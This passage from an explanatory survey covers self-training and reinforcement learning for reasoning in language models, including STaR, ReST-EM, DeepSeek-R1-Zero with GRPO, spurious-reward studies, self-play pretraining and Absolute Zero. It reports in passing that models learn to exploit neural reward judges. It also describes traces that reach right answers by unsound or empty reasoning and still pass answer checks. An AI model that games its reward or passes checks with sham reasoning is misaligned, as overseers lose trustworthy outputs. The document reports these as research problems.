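*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which cites expert iteration as an inspiration, applied this loop to written reasoning. Earlier work had shown that language models do better if they write out their reasoning before they answer. Training them to do so took thousands of explanations written by people, but STaR starts with about ten.

The researchers used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion adjustable numbers. Their main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life with five options each, of which 9,741 were for training. The method has five steps:

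1. The model sees the ten worked examples followed by a new question, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It gets one attempt at each question, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the trace if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the question as a hint, and the model tries to write a trace that leads to it. The researchers call this *rationalization*. If the new trace ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as though the model had needed no help.
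4. The original GPT-J trains on all the traces kept in this round.
5. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, until its accuracy stops rising.

Training restarts from the original model in every round to limit overfitting, which here means learning the training questions too closely.

Rationalization is used because filtering alone gives the model nothing to learn from the questions it fails. One of the ten examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Explaining why the answer is a grocery cart is much easier than coming up with that answer unaided. When GPT-J was trained to add numbers, it began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. Rationalization raised this to 32% after one round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without rationalization, it generally did badly on each length until it had learned the one before.

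### The link to policy gradients

STaR looks like supervised training on a filtered dataset, but it is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. Let p(t) be the probability that the model writes a complete attempt t, and let R(t) be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The expected reward on a question is the pass rate:

J = Σ p(t) R(t)

Training should move the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises J, which is its gradient. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, that direction is

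∇J = Σ p(t) R(t) ∇log p(t)

This is an average over the model's own attempts, so sampling attempts gives an estimate of it. Methods that update the model using such an estimate are called *policy gradient* methods. A wrong attempt has R = 0 and contributes nothing, as if it had been discarded, while a correct attempt contributes ∇log p(t), the adjustment supervised training would make to imitate it.

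STaR departs from the formula by using the single most probable attempt rather than a random sample, and by updating the model many times before collecting new data. Its rationalized traces also come from a different distribution, because the model wrote them with the answer in view. These differences don't change the main limitation, which is that the model doesn't learn what to avoid from failed attempts.

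### What STaR achieved

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, ten worked examples, no further training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, trained to give the answer directly | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (30 times larger), trained to give the answer directly | 73.0% |

The near-tie with a model 30 times larger drew the most attention, but it compares a small model that writes out its reasoning with a large one that doesn't. The 60.0% is a fairer baseline because it comes from the same model with the same questions and answer key. Self-written reasoning added 12.5 points to it. The scores are slightly inflated, since Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it levelled off and reported the best result. People score about 89%.

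On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-J scored 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% when trained to answer directly and 3.1% when given only worked examples. Rationalization hardly helped there, adding traces for only 0.5% of the training problems.

The researchers also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same correct answers, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to ones written by people. Zelikman and colleagues rightly don't take this as a sign of human-level reasoning. The human explanations came from an earlier crowdsourced dataset, and a later version of that dataset contains the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times. Human-built training data can be so bad that a loop with an answer key can improve on it without producing very good explanations.

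### Right answers from bad reasoning

The loop can only start if the model already does better than chance. It did not start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, even on addition.

Chance can also let bad traces through the filter. Random guessing has a pass rate of 0.2 on five-option questions, so by the earlier arithmetic, eight attempts would yield a "correct" but worthless trace for 83% of them. On yes-or-no questions, a single guess passes half the time. Zelikman and colleagues call this an open problem and give examples of bad traces that passed. In one, the model was asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text. It wrote that it must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text, and that the answer was therefore a meeting.

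Hints can make this worse. In a version of the experiment that included hints during training, the model was asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was the train station. The trace passed because its answer matched the key.

Researchers have disagreed about the remedy. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied attempts instead of rationalizing, and found that it consistently gave worse models because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues found the same problem with rationalization and chose to sample instead. The results may differ because Zelikman's model, GPT-J, was much weaker, and more of its correct answers were probably luck. Sampling became common in later versions of STaR, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025). Some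 later work still uses rationalization and still gets faulty reasoning. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), a model that was given the right label tended to write only that "the answer is provided". The researchers had to write a detailed prompt and use a second language model to remove such traces.

Answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a model can still reach them by unsound reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. The model often reached the right answer to competition problems by unsound steps. Some were coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, which the paper calls miracle steps, the correct result appeared abruptly after a failed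 derivation. When the model was made to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model had probably memorised some of the answers in pretraining.

Training on such traces may also limit how long self-training keeps improving a model. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran five rounds of self-training on GSM8K, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model with 80.5% accuracy. With no filter, accuracy fell to 73.2%. Keeping every solution with a correct answer raised it to 86.6% by the third round, but it then slipped to 85.8%. A stricter filter, which also recalculated the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps, rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers, and accuracy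 rose to 91.0%. The experiment used one small model and one set of easy problems, and the filter works only because grade-school arithmetic is simple to recalculate.

### ReST-EM and human-written solutions

In 2023, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues) applied a version of the loop called ReST-EM to much larger models, Google's PaLM 2. It used 7,500 competition problems with an answer key from the MATH dataset, and 2,342 introductory programming problems with test cases from the APPS dataset. The model wrote 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. As in STaR, each round of training started again from the original model.

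The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard method in statistics that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step defines a target distribution over attempts,

q(t) = p(t) R(t) / s

The distribution q is the model's own distribution with the wrong attempts removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The second step trains the model to match q. If it matched q perfectly, it would solve every training problem with a nonzero pass rate on every attempt. In practice, it sees only a few samples from q, and the improvement matters only if it carries over to new problems.

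It did carry over, by about 6 percentage points on both test sets for the larger models. Training on the model's own solutions also beat training on human-written ones by a wide margin, but each problem had up to ten model solutions and typically only one by a person. Singh and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 mathematics problems that it had solved at least once. The copy trained on one randomly chosen model solution per problem still outperformed the copy trained on one human solution per problem.

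They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would have written. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from either human solutions or its own. The larger model's solutions probably helped more than the smaller model's own because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

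The gains ran out quickly. On mathematics, accuracy reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly. On programming, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second made the model worse on new problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems, and the programming set was about a third the size of the mathematics set.

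In STaR and ReST-EM, the model wrote the worked solutions, apart from a handful of examples in the prompt. People still wrote the questions and the answer keys or test cases, and the model's general knowledge still came from pretraining. This saves people work because a worked solution takes much longer to write than a final answer, and Singh and colleagues got significant gains from as few as 1,000 questions. But the early overfitting suggests that extra computation cannot replace new questions indefinitely.

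### What came after

Large-scale reinforcement learning on checked answers, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has since largely replaced these loops. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two approaches on a synthetic counting task, with a small model that started at 67.3% accuracy. Both used the same 100 problems, the same checker and 19,200 attempts in total. One round of training on correct solutions left accuracy between about 66% and 70%, depending on the choice of problems, while reinforcement learning reached 74% to 79%. On a subset of problems the model sometimes solved, three rounds of the older loop made up about 30% of the difference.

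Some of the older loop's disadvantage came from the solutions it kept for training. In the set with an even mix of difficulties, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions. Singh and colleagues had limited the number of solutions per problem, but Chaudhry did not. Reinforcement learning also used failed attempts, and it drew fresh samples from the current model 300 times instead of three. In earlier studies that refreshed the samples at every step, training on filtered solutions performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Anthony and colleagues had similarly found that frequent small updates clearly beat three large rounds in Hex.

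## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what the pretrained model contributes

STaR started from about ten human-written worked examples, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used none for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that became good at competition mathematics through large-scale reinforcement learning on checked answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they left out worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could find by itself.

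### The training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a short instruction to write the reasoning first and then the answer, with markers around each, but no advice on how to reason.

A program then computed two rewards and added them. The accuracy reward depended only on the final result. For mathematics, the program compared the model's answer with a reference answer, and for programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model used the markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

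People still supplied most of the questions and answer keys. In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of which a program generated. They excluded mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so it wrote about 5.3 million attempts, and nobody had to write a solution. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through the questions, which works out to an average of about 26 attempts per question and implies a set of about 208,000 questions, more than the supplement lists.

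### Scoring each answer against its group

The training method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The method then computes how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group, which is its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Without the format reward, a group of eight answers, two of them correct, would have two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer would have an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

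| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. On all other questions, the model also learns from the failed attempts, which STaR discarded.

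The policy changes while it trains on a batch of answers, so GRPO tracks the ratio ρᵢ between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so an answer has no further effect once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. D measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it started.

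An older method, *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is difficult for long reasoning traces because the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute and is easier to run.

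### Higher scores and longer traces

The researchers tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

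The reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although Guo and colleagues gave no reward for length. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. The simplest explanation is that longer attempts were more often correct, so training made them more common. Length also depended on a cap that DeepSeek chose, which was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and double that afterward. Accuracy and length both jumped when the cap was raised, so the old cap had probably limited both.

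### What the released model added back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model had trained only on problems with checkable answers, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore added human-derived data back when training DeepSeek-R1, the model it intended for the public.

DeepSeek-R1's training began with thousands of R1-Zero's traces that were readable and ended in the right answer. According to Guo and colleagues, human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The model trained on these before its first round of RL, which also rewarded it for staying in one language. DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 examples for supervised training. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, filtered to keep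 correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and included examples used to train an earlier chatbot. A final round of RL used both rule-based rewards and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the rewritten traces and first RL-free training stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
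| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the human-style traces improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of that dataset. Later training recovered the AIME loss, but the final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek therefore needed human-derived data mainly to make the model pleasant and broadly useful, since the RL stage made it strong at mathematics without human reasoning traces.

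The pretrained model had already been trained on plenty of human reasoning. Its training data, 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. If that is all RL does, training on self-generated traces makes a model more reliable without extending what it can do.

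### The case that RL only makes existing ability more reliable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If RL creates new ability, the RL-trained model should solve problems that the pretrained model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts. The paper compared RL-trained models with their original versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, as well as programming problems and questions about images.

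The trained models were clearly better with one attempt. But as the number of attempts grew, the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

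| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model can get better on average while solving fewer problems given many attempts. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0.001. Average accuracy rises from about 16% to 45%. But the chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%, while the model was already almost certain to solve the easier one.

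Lucky guesses could undermine this kind of test. Random guessing would solve a given AIME problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful traces for the hardest problems. The pretrained model solved 25 such problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and had at least one sound trace for 24 of them. On AIME, five of six clear cases had at least one sound trace. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

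Nearly all the problems solved after RL had also been solved before it. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the pretrained model solved 23, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

This is good evidence that short RL runs on models of this size add little that is new. The evidence that RL shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is weaker. After 150 steps of training, models trained with six different RL algorithms all scored slightly higher than the pretrained model on the MATH-500 benchmark with 256 attempts. On the competition problems, the loss was under one point after 150 steps. It grew with longer training, to about three points on the training problems and five on the new ones.

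Yue and colleagues contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from random play. A language model can't start randomly because it needs pretraining to make useful attempts likely enough to learn from, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already does. Training on a stronger model's traces did not have this limitation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces outperformed its pretrained starting point at every number of attempts, but those traces brought in information from outside the model.

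### Longer training and wider search

Researchers at NVIDIA replied with Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trains for thousands of steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the extra steps could extend the range of problems a model solves.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared a ProRL model with its starting model. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. On graphs with 15 points, the starting model solved 10% of the puzzles in one attempt and all of them in 512, while the ProRL model solved all of them in one. The gain there was in reliability, since the starting model could already solve the puzzles given enough attempts. On graphs with 20 points, the starting model solved none in one or two attempts, while the ProRL model solved 88% in one and 98%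 in two. Such a large change is hard to describe as a small adjustment to what the model already did. On some other tasks, the ProRL model's range had shrunk.

ProRL eventually stalled as well. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and increased the number of attempts per question to 512. This brought further gains, while continuing the original training made the model slightly worse. A problem that the model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of yielding a correct answer in 16 attempts, but a 40% chance in 512. However, training from hour 98 to hour 174 raised the mathematics score only from 62.6 to 63.0.

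*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes the pretrained model better at individual steps, which lets it reach solutions it never produced before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so a success is unlikely to occur in a test with 256 attempts or during an RL run. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. The full solution is new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do every step.

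### Gains from random rewards

Surprising evidence about pretraining comes from rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Deciding the reward by a coin toss still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

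The researchers found that the model often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run it, and that this habit explains much of the result. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

A random reward should change nothing on average, because it pushes equally in every direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues traced the effect to GRPO's clipping, which favours what the model already tends to do. If ε is 0.2, clipping stops upward pushes on a token once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach that limit, since it can become at most 1.11 times as likely, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Common tokens therefore gain more from random upward pushes than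 rare ones do.

Correct rewards still matter. The random reward rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and some got worse. Even for the Qwen model, rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data.

Other researchers doubt that clipping is the full explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, notes that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. The review also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. It treats the question as open.

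*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to test what pretraining contributes. It applied RL to versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions barely improved, even with true rewards. Later versions improved more with true rewards, and some from mid-training, a late stage that follows the main pretraining, also reached high accuracy with random rewards. So even a perfect verifier helps little until the model has learned enough to produce answers worth rewarding.

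### What RL changes in the text

By late 2026, researchers could trace much of RL's effect to a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the pretrained model write the answers, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the full gain. Forcing the pretrained model to start with the word "Alright" produced 35% of the gain by itself.

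Each substituted token changes everything that follows it, so RL does more than these results may suggest. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's own. Using the pretrained model's most likely token at the same places gave only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from which tokens RL supplied. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the pretrained model further towards its own most likely answers without using RL. This added a few points on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. RL therefore does more than strengthen existing preferences, even though the pretrained model can write nearly all of the solution.

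The mixture's results also suggest that accuracy can improve without narrowing the range. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, although it had to run both models at every token.

Studies of the models' internals disagree about whether RL builds something new. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 stages of RL. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal signals of arithmetic errors were no clearer at the end. On a test of 128 problems, the share it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. This does not fit the claim that RL always narrows a model, but the difference is only three problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning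 that were undetectable early in RL and significant by the end, and presents them as evidence that RL built something new.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is technically within a model's range but too rare to use. The experiments consistently indicate that the pretrained model supplies most of the steps, and that RL gets its first successes from what the model can already do. They used fairly small models, so they don't establish how far longer training, more varied problems and larger models can extend a model's range.

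### Removing the pretrained model

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to replace pretraining itself with self-play. They started with two small networks whose numbers were random. The *generator* writes computer programs, and the *learner* predicts what those programs print. One round works like this:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a tiny language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts.
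2. A *universal Turing machine*, which is a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation, runs each program and prints a sequence of bytes. The researchers designed the language so that every program runs without errors.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, just as a language model trains on text.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and learns to write more like the best ones.

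No one needs to check the data, because whatever the machine prints is the right answer. Deciding which programs are worth learning from is harder. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was difficult to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes, and the learner gains nothing from those.

They chose a reward based on *learning progress*. For the output y of a program, the reward is

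r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ Δ⟩|

∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's prediction error, which shows how the learner's parameters would have to change to predict y better. Δ is the change in those parameters since the halfway point of the training so far, and P adjusts for the size of the training steps. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

If we ignore P, a learner with only two parameters might have a recent change of (3, 0). A sequence it has already mastered has a gradient near (0, 0), so the reward is about 0. Random bytes might have the gradient (0, 2), which is large but unrelated to anything the learner has learned, so the reward is again 0. A sequence that builds on recent progress might have the gradient (−1, 0.5), which gives a reward of 3. The generator therefore favours programs that are neither too easy nor impossible to learn from.

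The researchers then measured the learner's prediction error on real data, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which had served as training examples. The error fell predictably as they spent more computation C, following a *power law*:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is a floor that more computation doesn't lower, and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor. The fitted rates were broadly similar across most kinds of data, with DNA the exception, and comparable to those for models trained directly on such data. But the floor is higher for a model that has never seen real data, so its error can stay higher even when the rate is similar.

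To test whether the generator mattered, Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution that covers every possible program but favours short ones. The error fell much more slowly than it did with the generator. Among 164 million random programs, some printed arithmetic sequences, but none printed Fibonacci or geometric ones. The generator had written both by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

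The researchers also compared self-play with training data generated from artificial grammars. The grammars gave better results on text and code, which they resemble, but self-play did much better on images, music and speech. Without further training, the self-play learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input.

Despite the "zero data" in the title, the researchers used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. This gave the method a small amount of information from real data, so the results on images, speech and music are cleaner evidence of transfer than those on text and DNA. The tuning doesn't explain the advantage over random programs, because the researchers tuned the random-program method with the same data. People also designed the machine and the reward,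 and they chose the reward after trying several others. The largest models had under 25 million adjustable numbers, less than a twenty-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and it is unknown whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

Training on program output can teach a model patterns that recur in many kinds of data, such as copying, counting and nesting, but not particular facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France or how a certain drug affects the liver. Cowsik and colleagues therefore suggest starting self-play from a model already trained on natural data, rather than replacing that data, to see whether self-play can keep improving the model once new text becomes scarce or expensive.

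## Systems that write their own training problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote its own solutions but relied mostly on questions from people. In several newer systems, the model writes the questions too.

In these systems, a *proposer* generates tasks and a *solver* attempts them. The same network often plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

### The loop, step by step

The details vary, but one round usually goes like this:

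1. The proposer writes a task. Its prompt often includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.
2. A program checks that the task is valid, for example by running the code in it, and finds or records the right answer. Invalid tasks never reach the solver. This filter is the *data gate*, and *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that training collapses irreversibly without it, whatever the rewards.
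3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, and a verifier marks every attempt. The share of correct attempts is an estimate of the pass rate.
4. The solver receives a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer receives a reward that depends on the pass rate, and reinforcement learning updates both roles.

The hope is that the tasks get harder as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength.

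### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach the most

Suppose the solver makes G attempts at a task with pass rate p, and each attempt earns 1 or 0. GRPO, the training method used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. That happens if every attempt succeeds, which has probability p^G, or if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of getting no learning signal is therefore

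p^G + (1 − p)^G

The slope of this expression is G(p^(G−1) − (1 − p)^(G−1)), which is zero only at p = 0.5, where the chance is smallest. With eight attempts, the chance is under 1% at p = 0.5, but it rises steeply for very hard and very easy tasks.

| Pass rate p | Chance of no signal, G = 8 | Proposer reward 1 − \|2p − 1\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.50 |
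| 0.50 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.10 |

Groups split evenly between correct and incorrect attempts also produce larger policy updates. If k of the G attempts are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and these sum to √(k(G − k)). For eight attempts, the sum is 4 when four are correct and 2.65 when one or seven are.

A natural reward for the proposer is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's success rate on the task. The reward is 1 for a task that the solver gets right half the time and falls to 0 for a task that it always or never solves. It only measures whether the solver will get a training signal, so a useful task and a pointless one that is equally hard earn the same reward.

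### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models entirely on Python exercises that the models wrote for themselves. Each exercise starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles the smallest number in a list, so that [4, 3, 9] gives 6. The solver can then face three kinds of task:

- In *deduction*, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
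- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. The list [3] is as good an answer as [4, 3, 9], so the check runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
- In *induction*, it sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The check runs its program on other pairs that it has not seen.

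The proposer writes programs and inputs, and the Python interpreter computes the outputs, so the proposer can set a problem without knowing the answer. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky modules, or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

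For deduction and abduction, the interpreter accepts only correct answers, provided that two runs are enough to expose any randomness. An incorrect program can still pass the test cases used to check induction.

Absolute Zero gives its proposer an asymmetric reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, except that a task earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. In practice, this favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. The system estimates p from only eight attempts, and the solver usually fails all eight on a nearly impossible task, so the proposer gets no reward. The expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.07 at a pass rate of 0.01 and peaks at about 0.65 when p is near 0.26.

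The main results are for models with 7 billion parameters. The code score averages three programming benchmarks, the mathematics score averages six mathematics benchmarks, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

| Starting model and training | Curated examples | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no RL | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
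| Qwen2.5-7B, no RL | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The best Absolute Zero model beat the best model trained on human-curated examples by 1.8 points overall, but it started from a version of Qwen that was already better at code. In a fairer comparison, where every run started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored between the two models trained on curated mathematics problems, so self-written exercises roughly matched human-curated ones at this size.

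The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because none of the training tasks were mathematics problems. The coding model gained 15.2 points, while models trained on human-curated code gained 0.65 on average. Qwen may already have had some of this ability from pretraining, since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematics model improved greatly even with random rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points overall from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-curated problems. Larger Qwen models gained more than smaller ones.

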